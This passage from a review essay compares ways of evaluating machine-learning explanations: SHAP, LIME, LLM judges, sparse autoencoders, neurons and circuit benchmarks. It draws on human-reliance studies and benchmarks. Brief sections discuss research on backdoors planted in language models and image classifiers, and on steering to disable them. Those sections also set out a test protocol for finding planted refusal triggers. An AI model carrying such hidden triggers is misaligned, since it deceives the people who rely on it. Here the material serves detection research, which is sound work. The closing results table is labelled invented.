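| Agreement with the model | 72% | 92% |
| Under-reliance (right answers rejected) | 20% | 5% |
| Over-reliance (wrong answers accepted) | 40% | 80% |
| Gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers | 40 points | 15 points |
| Correct final decisions | 76 | 80 |

The explanations raised agreement with the model by 20 points and accuracy from 76% to 80%, but they made people much worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Without explanations, people accepted 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accepted 95% and 80%. The model alone is also right 80% of the time, so the group with explanations did no better than people who accept every answer without looking. Measuring only agreement would therefore make the explanations look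 far more successful than they were.

The improvement in accuracy came from the model being right most of the time. Explanations saved 12 right answers that people would have rejected and cost them 8 errors that they would have caught. If the model were right with probability p and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the change in accuracy would be

0.15p − 0.40(1 − p)

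This is 0.04 when p is 0.8, as in the table, zero when p is about 0.73, and −0.07 for a model that is right 60% of the time. Explanations that help people use one model would therefore harm them if the model were slightly less accurate.

It also matters how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm is 3 × 8 + 16 = 40 without explanations and 3 × 16 + 4 = 52 with them. In this example, explanations increase the total harm whenever accepting a wrong answer is more than 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as is probably the case when the error is a missed cancer.

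Agreement can also overstate a model's influence, because people may have already reached the same answer on their own. To measure influence more directly, researchers can record each person's answer, show the model's advice and count how often people switch. A high switching rate is good only if people mostly switch to right answers. People who have just committed to an answer may also think harder about the advice than people who see it immediately, so switching rates could make over-reliance look rarer than it is in ordinary use.

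Over-reliance and under-reliance rates are the most informative of these measures, but only when read together, because people can score zero on over-reliance by rejecting every answer, or on under-reliance by accepting every answer. Calculating the rates requires knowing the right answers. The over-reliance rate also usually depends on few cases. In the example, there are 20 wrong answers, so each one moves the rate by 5 percentage points.

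High over-reliance isn't always a mistake either. If people can't tell which answers are wrong, accepting all 100 gives them 80 correct decisions, while the more sceptical group without explanations made 76. A fair report would include both rates, along with the accuracy of people alone, the model alone and the two together.

### Experiments in which people made decisions

In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues warned in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* that researchers often replace the real decision with an easier task, such as predicting the model's answer (simulatability). They found that neither results on the easier task nor ratings of trust and preference predicted how well people made the real decision with the model's help. Good simulatability is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will improve decisions.

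People who have to predict the model's answer must pay attention to the explanation, because it is their main source of information. But people who have to decide about a case can ignore the explanation and copy the model's answer, or ignore both and rely on their own judgement.

A 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues used three datasets on which the model was about as accurate as the participants, so each could in principle correct the other. The model's advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

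In the same year, Jesus and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP with fraud analysts, the kind of people the methods are meant for. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality Without Usefulness* that analysts were less accurate with these explanations than with the raw data alone. This result is more relevant to practice than most experiments with volunteers, though it concerns one task at one kind of company.

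These experiments are several years old, but they separately test questions that a trust questionnaire combines. They are good evidence that explanations can raise acceptance without improving judgement. They don't show that this always happens, and it probably depends on whether readers know enough about the subject to recognise a bad reason.

### Readable accounts of SHAP values

Many people find a list of SHAP values hard to read, so developers now use language models to turn the list into prose. Lukassen and colleagues tested whether this prose helps. Their model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote short accounts of 60 predictions and their SHAP values, in a style that had scored well for quality in earlier work.

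The readers in this experiment were the same two language models. No people took part, so what Lukassen and colleagues measured is the readers' accuracy and stated confidence, not human trust. The readers always had the SHAP values and, in most of the tasks, figures for the model's past accuracy. Only the prose varied:

| Task | Correct without prose | Correct with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
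| Predict how the forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate an error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without prose | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise an ordinary forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The differences in the top three rows were not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The bottom row shows a clear result. There, Lukassen and colleagues had altered the record of earlier weeks, making it too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones, so the forecasts were badly wrong about the household. The prose described the SHAP values for these forecasts as if nothing were wrong, and readers became half as likely to notice a problem.

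The bottom two rows can be read in the same way as the yes-or-no example. Without prose, readers called 95% of ordinary forecasts and 70% of corrupted ones reliable, a gap of 25 points. With prose, the figures were 98.3% and 85%, a gap of 13 points. The prose made readers more likely to call both kinds of forecast reliable and less able to tell them apart.

The SHAP values correctly described how the model had used the corrupted figures, and the prose described those values. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the model even when readers should not trust the forecast.

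Lukassen and colleagues also gave some readers prose that belonged to a different week. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 with no prose, 3.95 with the right prose and 3.90 with the wrong prose. They conclude that text raises confidence, whatever its content. That may be true, but the evidence is thin because the rise with the wrong prose fell just short of statistical significance, and in the separate error-estimation task even the right prose had no significant effect on confidence.

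Experiments with people have had broadly similar results. Lukassen and colleagues cite work by Shymanski and colleagues in which users were as satisfied with empty explanations as with ones they could act on. Lukassen and colleagues expect human readers to be more susceptible to fluent prose than language models are, but they haven't tested this.

### Language models as judges of explanations

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so a language model is an attractive substitute. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five methods, including LIME and SHAP, on eight qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The model played one of four roles, such as a manager or a user with no technical background, and produced over 17,000 sets of ratings.

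To check the judge, they recruited 48 people to rate four written explanations for one prediction task, whether a telephone customer would leave. Two explanations came from SHAP and two from DiCE, a method that lists small changes to the input that would alter the prediction. Rating each explanation on eight qualities gave 32 average ratings from people and 32 from the judge. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.69.

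That figure can look better than it is, because it mixes two kinds of agreement. The judge gave much higher ratings for clarity (5.7 on average over the whole study) than for helping the user act (2.9). If people also find explanations clearer than they are actionable, the correlation will be high even when the judge and the people disagree about which explanation is better. Choosing between explanations requires agreement within each quality, and there the results vary wildly:

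| Quality | Rank correlation between judge and people |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | 1.00 |
| Transparency | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness | 0.80 |
| Overall interpretability | 0.63 |
| Clarity | 0.39 |
| Helping users adjust their trust | 0.20 |
| Helping users act | −0.89 |

Each correlation comes from only four explanations. Two random rankings of four items match perfectly one time in 24, so neither the perfect correlations nor the negative one means much. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these patterns exploratory and recommend using the judge to supplement human studies. For trust in particular, they have little evidence that it can replace people.

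The correlation of 0.80 for faithfulness raises a different problem, since neither the people nor the judge could know whether an explanation was faithful. The judge receives the explanation, a description of the task, the type of model, the name of the explanation method and, for single cases, the prediction and some of the inputs, but it can't run the model. For the loan applicant whose Shapley values are 0.5 for a steady income and 0.2 for a clean record, an explanation with the two numbers swapped would look just as sensible and still add up to 0.7. Nobody could tell which was correct without running the model on other inputs.

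Such a judge can notice when an explanation contradicts itself and use what it has learned about the method's reputation. The results suggest that reputation strongly affects its ratings. The researchers estimated that the choice of explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the judge's faithfulness ratings, and SHAP scored highest. The judge also rated explanations of logistic regression as more faithful than explanations of other models. Both preferences may be sensible on average, but they don't help anyone identify which SHAP explanations are wrong.

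Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the ratings with deletion curves. If the judge could detect faithfulness in this sense, ratings should rise with larger changes in the model's output, but the correlation was −0.13. Ratings did rise with the stability of explanations, with correlations of up to 0.75, but the researchers caution that this may be partly because SHAP was both more stable than LIME and more highly rated.

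Researchers could settle much of this with a null test. They could shuffle each attribution's values among the features, or label LIME's output as SHAP's, and see whether the faithfulness ratings change. If shuffling made no difference, the ratings would be measuring how plausible the explanations seem.

The same limit applies to automatic scores based on human preferences. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* introduces a score that predicts which explanations of image models people prefer. The score can save researchers from running another survey, but it predicts only preference.

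Language models are more useful as stand-ins for people when their answers can be scored as right or wrong. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) had both language models and people predict a flower classifier's outputs with LIME, with examples of similar flowers or with no explanation, and recorded their accuracy as well as their opinions. Lukassen and colleagues ran a similar test with forecasts. A language model's accuracy on such a task doesn't prove that people would respond the same way, but the score doesn't depend on the model's preferences.

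### Whether explanations can calibrate trust

Some researchers think that explanations are poorly suited to judging whether a model's answer is right, partly because an attribution describes why the model gave an answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. The loan applicant's attributions of 0.5 and 0.2 are the same whether or not this person would repay. To judge the answer from them, the reader must already know which reasons are good ones.

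Readers sometimes know which features should affect a prediction. LIME's best-known example works because anyone can see that the word "Posting" is a bad reason to classify a message as atheist. But people often consult a model because they lack such knowledge. A patient does not know which part of a mole should matter, so a map that highlights the wrong part may look as convincing as any other.

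In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) also argue against explaining a model with a second, simpler one. If the simpler model matched the original completely, people could use it instead, and there would be no black box to explain. If it doesn't, the explanation is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is. They want experts to test and certify the system's predictions instead, so that users can rely on a verified record without understanding the mechanism.

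The argument is incomplete, because an explanation can be accurate about one question without reproducing the whole model. Shapley values, for example, can accurately divide the difference between two loan scores among the inputs, and researchers can measure how well an attribution predicts the effect of changing an input. Still, Afroogh and colleagues are probably right that a model's track record is a better basis for trust than an explanation of its mechanism, at least for users who can't evaluate the explanation. Newen and colleagues found some support for this. Their 196 participants compared a model that scored 99% on one test and 80% on another with a model that scored 95% and 90%. They trusted the second more, which was sensible because its accuracy was more consistent. In another part of the study, people who saw a detailed map of a model's uncertainty reported no more trust or satisfaction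 than people who saw only accuracy figures.

A track record covers many cases, but the user has to decide about one. A certificate that a model is right 80% of the time doesn't identify which answers are wrong. To reject individual wrong answers, people need information about the case in front of them.

One way to reduce over-reliance is to keep the explanations but change when people see the model's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested what they call cognitive forcing, such as making people commit to their own answer before they see the model's. This reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a developer who chose a design by user satisfaction would have rejected the most effective ones. Ventura and colleagues, who reviewed such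 work, report that cognitive forcing can also improve joint performance. However, it takes time and helps only people who have a useful opinion of their own to compare with the model's.

Another approach is to tell people what the model can't do. Ventura and colleagues tested this in their skin-cancer study, registering their hypotheses in advance. Some participants first received little information, some saw examples of confident or uncertain predictions, and one group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a great deal. Everyone then saw 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with the model's cancer score, a score for how familiar the picture was to the model, and an Integrated Gradients map of important pixels.

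Examples of confident and uncertain predictions made no clear difference. The warning about altered pictures shifted people's ratings of single cases, compared with the group that received little information. It had no reliable effect on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers allowed for people's prior attitudes. Whether the warning brought trust closer to the model's performance depended on the benchmark. The two groups differed significantly on three of six benchmarks when people rated their trust, and on four of six when they estimated accuracy. Ventura and colleagues call the effects inconsistent.

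They also found that participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is weaker evidence against learning than it seems, because participants never saw the correct diagnoses, so they could notice that a confident score looked odd but couldn't tell whether it was wrong. Users who get feedback could learn much more.

Ventura and colleagues also infer that people picked up on the quality of the model's predictions, but their design doesn't support this well. There were five sets of 15 pictures, and the model was more accurate on some than on others. Their evidence is that the set explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's case ratings were from the model's performance, while the information people received beforehand explained about 3%. But the set could explain all of that variation even if nobody noticed any difference in quality. If everyone always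 reported 70% trust, they would be perfectly calibrated on a set where the model was right 70% of the time and off by 20 points on one where it was right half the time. The variation in the ratings themselves is a better guide to what people noticed, and the set explained only 6% of it.

The study had no group without explanations and recorded no decisions, so it can't establish whether the pixel maps helped or whether anyone would have acted differently. Its evidence about warnings is mildly encouraging at best.

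Lukassen and colleagues suggest a more specific warning. Before any prose, the user would see a separate signal that an input is unlike the training data. This could help in cases like their corrupted forecasts. The familiarity score in the skin-cancer study was such a signal, but every participant saw it, so its effect remains unknown. To measure that effect, a study would need to show the signal to only one of two groups and count how many right and wrong answers each group accepts.

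None of these experiments tested a sparse autoencoder or an activation verbalizer, and their results may not carry over because the readers of those tools are mostly researchers and auditors. The risk from fluent prose seems at least as great, since a verbalizer writes confident sentences about things its reader can't check. Torrielli and colleagues found that the confidence an activation oracle states is useless, while agreement between its repeated answers separates right from wrong fairly well. An experiment could show auditors true and false descriptions with and without that agreement figure, and measure whether the figure widens the gap between how often they accept true descriptions and how often they accept false ones.

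## Comparing old and new methods on the same task

On models of house prices, SHAP's rankings had a correlation of 0.63 with the effects of changing the inputs. On a language model, labels for SAE latents scored 0.90 on how well they predicted when a latent fires. SHAP makes no such prediction, so the two scores don't show which method is better. Ranking the methods would require scoring both on the same task.

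Researchers can compare old and new explanation methods using a shared intervention or a shared task. In a shared intervention, they use each explanation to predict what will happen when they change something in the model, then make the change and score the predictions. In a shared task, they give the explanations to people or programs with the same job, such as finding a planted fault, and count the successes. Interventions are easy to repeat, but an accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that anyone can use the explanation.

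### SHAP applied to SAE latents

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, combined the two methods. They used SHAP to rank an SAE's latents and checked the rankings by changing the latents. The model was GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and the SAE had 32,768 latents on its seventh layer. The texts were sentences from film reviews. The experiment had four steps:

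1. Run each sentence through GPT-2 and record the latents at the last token.
2. Train a probe to predict from the latents whether the review is positive. One probe was linear (76% accurate) and another was a small neural network (74%).
3. Score each latent's contribution to the probe's output with SHAP, with Integrated Gradients and with a simpler method that uses the gradient at a single point.
4. Change one latent at a time inside GPT-2 and measure how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word shifts.

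The main comparison covered the 116 latents that the linear probe used and that fired on at least 5% of sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed steered GPT-2 with each latent and calculated two rank correlations. The one for importance is high if latents with large attributions have large effects, whatever their sign. The one for direction is high if latents with positive attributions push GPT-2 towards "wonderful". Asterisks mark results that remained significant after a correction for the number of tests:

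| Probe | Attribution | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Single-point gradient | 0.20 | −0.03 |

SHAP and the gradient methods give the same values on a linear probe by definition. They can differ on the neural network, where their rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. They agreed with one another much better than they predicted the effects on GPT-2, where a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ranks.

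These attributions probably failed to predict direction because they are averages over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, a latent's average SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activation on those sentences and on 100 background sentences. Both samples contain the same kind of review, so the difference is mostly due to chance. If a latent has a weight of +2 and averages 0.50 on the background sentences and 0.48 on the others, its average SHAP value is −0.04, even though raising the latent raises the probe's score. Chance differences make the signs unreliable, but they tend to be larger for latents that vary more, so the sizes keep some information. The probe's weights don't depend on these differences, which would explain why they predicted direction better.

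SHAP values for single sentences did somewhat better than averaged values. In an ablation test on 100 sentences, using only the latents active in each sentence, the single-sentence values had an average correlation with the direction of the effect of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged values. Xie and Al-Moubayed count this in favor of single-sentence values, but most of the gap comes from the averaged values' negative correlations.

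Among active latents, single-sentence values had no advantage on importance (0.20 against 0.29). They had seemed far better when inactive latents were included (0.41 against −0.27 for the linear probe), because most of the latents with high averaged values were off in any given sentence, and ablating a latent that is off does nothing.

### Inserted and deleted sentiment

Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a test with a known cause. They either deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence or added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. They then scored the attributions by AUROC, the chance that a random latent that had changed ranks above a random unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP scored 0.79 for insertions but only 0.52 for deletions.

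They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents. The design may also have contributed. They always inserted words at the end of the sentence, right before the token where they recorded the latents, but deleted words from anywhere in the sentence. They also calculated SHAP values on the edited sentence, where the latents for a deleted word may already be inactive.

The interventions test GPT-2, although the attributions explain the probe. A latent can help a probe recognise a positive review without helping GPT-2 choose its next word, so SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still do badly on the interventions. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch because they wanted to test claims about the language model. Their results are stronger evidence against explaining GPT-2 through a probe than against SHAP itself.

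The study covers one small model, one SAE, one layer and one dataset. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 latents, none of the 150 correlations remained significant after correction. The average importance correlation for SHAP on the linear probe was again 0.26, so these smaller samples may not have been large enough to confirm a weak relationship.

### Choosing the strength and the control

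The result of a steering test can depend on the steering strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated one when added together. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so SAE latents may behave more predictably. Still, a comparison at one strength could favour one method because of the strength chosen, so researchers should report results at several strengths.

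Comparisons of steering methods also need to include random directions as a baseline. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested whether steering could switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) in 16 language models. Steering along a direction taken from a probe worked no better than steering along random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. The paper also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a method can appear to remove a behaviour cleanly when it has also damaged the model's writing.

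### Finding planted triggers

For an early benchmark based on a debugging task, Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 faults in an image classifier (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, 2023). One fault made the classifier label almost any picture with a smiley-face sticker as a bullfrog. Other faults were triggered by natural objects, such as a fork, or by a visual style applied to the whole picture.

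They tested 16 attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on pictures that contained sticker-type triggers. Each method's score was the correlation between its attribution map and the trigger's true position. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the change in the output, consistently beat an edge detector that ignores the model. On average, LIME beat the edge detector by a modest margin.

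Casper and colleagues then tested nine tools that generate images meant to make the model give the wrong answer, without access to any picture containing the trigger. They surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100, one for each tool and one for all the tools together. Participants saw the generated images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Even with the best single tools, people chose correctly less than half the time, and none of the tools worked for the style triggers.

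They conclude that the image-generating tools achieved more with less information. This is plausible, but the study doesn't rank the two kinds of tool directly, because it measured attribution maps by their correlation with the sticker and image-generating tools by people's answers to a quiz. Giving people the attribution maps would not have fixed this, because anyone looking at a picture with a smiley-face sticker on it could find the trigger without a map.

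### Locating mechanisms inside a model

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, put methods on a common scale by fixing the models, the prompts and the interventions. Part of their benchmark concerns circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. Each method ranks the connections in a network by importance. The evaluators keep the top-ranked share and replace what the other connections carry with values from a different prompt. They then calculate

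f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m measures the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to the other prompt. If the full model scores 10, the empty circuit scores 0 and the circuit scores 8, then f is 0.8. The final score is the area between f and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so zero is best.

One of the best methods adapts Integrated Gradients, an older attribution method, to connections inside the network. Across 11 combinations of model and task, it scored between 0.00 and 0.22 (lower is better), compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits. A method that compares the vectors at each end of a connection, without estimating the connection's effect on the output, did worse than random circuits on 3 of the 11 combinations.

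The benchmark also includes a network with a planted circuit. Two versions of the Integrated Gradients method identified the planted connections with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.81. Measuring the exact effect of replacing each connection scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 for random rankings. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this slow method, which may have lowered its score. They also point out that changing one connection at a time may not predict the effect of changing several, as in the loan model that needs only A or B.

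SAEs appear in a different part of the benchmark, which tests whether a method can isolate a single variable. For a multiple-choice question, one such variable is the position of the right answer. The evaluators take the part of the activation that supposedly holds it, replace that part with its value from another prompt and check whether the output changes as expected. The table shows the average success rate over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B:

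| What the evaluators replace | Answer position | A city's continent | The carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for this variable | 74% | 75% | 54% |
| Selected plain dimensions | 69% | 68% | 47% |
| Selected SAE latents | 55% | 64% | 38% |
| The whole activation | 47% | 53% | 35% |

The method in the top row has an advantage because it learns its directions from the variable itself. The comparison between plain dimensions and SAE latents is fairer because the same procedure selected both. The latents did worse on all three variables. For answer position, even replacing the whole activation (72%) beat replacing the selected latents (67%), using the best single layer for each.

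These scores depend on a guess about how the model works. Llama may add numbers without representing a carried 1, in which case no method could find it. The test also covers only variables that somebody has already named, while people often use SAEs to look for ones they haven't thought of. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries improved on the original methods by combining several circuit-finding methods and by using nonlinear methods to isolate variables.

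### SAEs against probes and prompts

For detecting a known concept, the obvious alternative to an SAE is a linear probe trained directly on the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared such probes with classifiers built on SAE latents on 113 datasets. The advantages that earlier work had reported for latents disappeared against stronger baselines, and some of the study's own early conclusions in favour of SAEs did not hold up against them either. The SAE-based classifiers also performed poorly when the test data differed from the training data.

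*Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a newer design that beats other SAEs on SAEBench's probing test, at both layers and both sparsity levels tested, but improves only marginally on the 113 datasets. A developer who looked only at SAEBench would overestimate the improvement.

Probing is a hard test for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* points out that even a dictionary of a model's "true" directions might give a classifier only a mild advantage over an ordinary probe. Performing worse than a probe therefore doesn't prove that an SAE's latents are meaningless. But someone who has labelled examples and only needs a detector has little reason to train an SAE.

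Mueller and colleagues compare their results with AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which SAEs did poorly against simple methods of steering a model. The simplest method, asking for the concept in the prompt, worked best.

Newer tools are more likely to outperform older ones when nobody knows what to look for, because developers can't train a probe for a concept they haven't identified. The hidden-objective game that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used is one such task.

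### Neurons against trained tools

Plain neurons are another simple baseline because they come with the model. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting them, partly because many respond to several unrelated things. In November 2026, two groups argued that neurons are easier to interpret than this suggests.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking program and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", which is the Gospel writer's name and part of the program's name, John the Ripper. An automatic label based on when the neuron fires doesn't include "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two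 unrelated concepts at the same time.

Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained tools. Neurons chosen by an AI agent or a similarity search generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers' advantage is partly due to those examples, which the neurons didn't need. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

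Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied a much larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The model therefore relies mostly on relatively few neurons at any one time, which is the kind of sparsity that people train SAEs to obtain.

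The AI agents' written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This figure isn't comparable with the median detection score of 0.75 for SAE labels in an earlier study. The agents ran experiments before describing the neurons, which most labelling models don't do. The 95% also comes from a comparison with random text, which inflates the scores of broad descriptions.

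The choice of attribution method can determine whether SAE latents outperform neurons. *Literature Review*, an online summary of a paper on tracing circuits through neurons, reports that neurons did worse than SAE latents until the researchers switched to a different attribution method, which closed the gap.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

Suppose a bank uses a language model to read applicants' letters and recommend approval or refusal. The bank wants to know whether SHAP or an SAE is better at exposing a hidden reason for refusals. The test needs one claim that both methods can get right or wrong, such as "the model refused this letter because it mentions X". SHAP scores the words in the letter. For the SAE, researchers ablate each active latent and rank the latents by how much this lowers the probability of refusal. An investigator then receives either the top five words or the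 labels of the top five latents.

The researchers train several copies of the bank's model to refuse letters with some harmless property X, leave one copy clean, and use both methods to explain the same copies. Before the test, they add X to letters and remove it to confirm that it changes the decision. A single word, such as "garden", may suit SHAP, while an apologetic tone spread over the whole letter may suit the SAE, so the test should include both kinds of property. It should also include several training methods, because planted habits vary in how easy they are to find. Any trigger an investigator reports in the clean copy is a false alarm.

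The random control for each method is five words or latents drawn at random from the same letter. The simple baseline is an investigator who can edit letters and see the new decision but has no explanation. Every investigator gets the same letters, the same access to the model and 30 minutes.

Equalising the computing budget is harder, because SHAP's computation grows with each letter, while an SAE needs most of its computation at the start. If SHAP takes 1,500 runs of the model per letter, and the SAE takes 600,000 runs to train and then 300 per letter, the two use the same number of runs at 500 letters. The SAE uses fewer only beyond that number, and labelling its latents would raise the number further. The researchers should therefore choose a realistic number of letters before the test.

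Suppose that 200 investigators take part, 40 in each group, and each examines one model with a planted trigger. These results are invented:

| What the investigator receives | Found the trigger (of 40) | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 13 | 3.0 |
| SHAP's top words | 20 | 3.6 |
| Random words from the letter | 14 | 3.5 |
| The SAE's top latents | 22 | 4.2 |
| Random latents that fire on the letter | 19 | 4.1 |

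The SAE has the most successes, with 22 to SHAP's 20, but 19 investigators succeed with random latents. Most of the SAE's benefit over no explanation therefore comes from giving people a list of themes to try, rather than from identifying the theme that caused the refusal. SHAP's ranking adds 15 percentage points over its random control, and the SAE's adds 7.5. A bank that only wants to find triggers would care about the total successes, while a researcher testing the claim about causes would care about the gains over the random controls.

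With groups this small, none of these differences is reliable. If the true success rates were 35% with random words and 50% with SHAP, the researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need far more people to compare the two methods' gains with each other.

The researchers record satisfaction but keep it out of the score. In this example, investigators are almost as satisfied with random latents as with the SAE's top latents, and they prefer both to SHAP.
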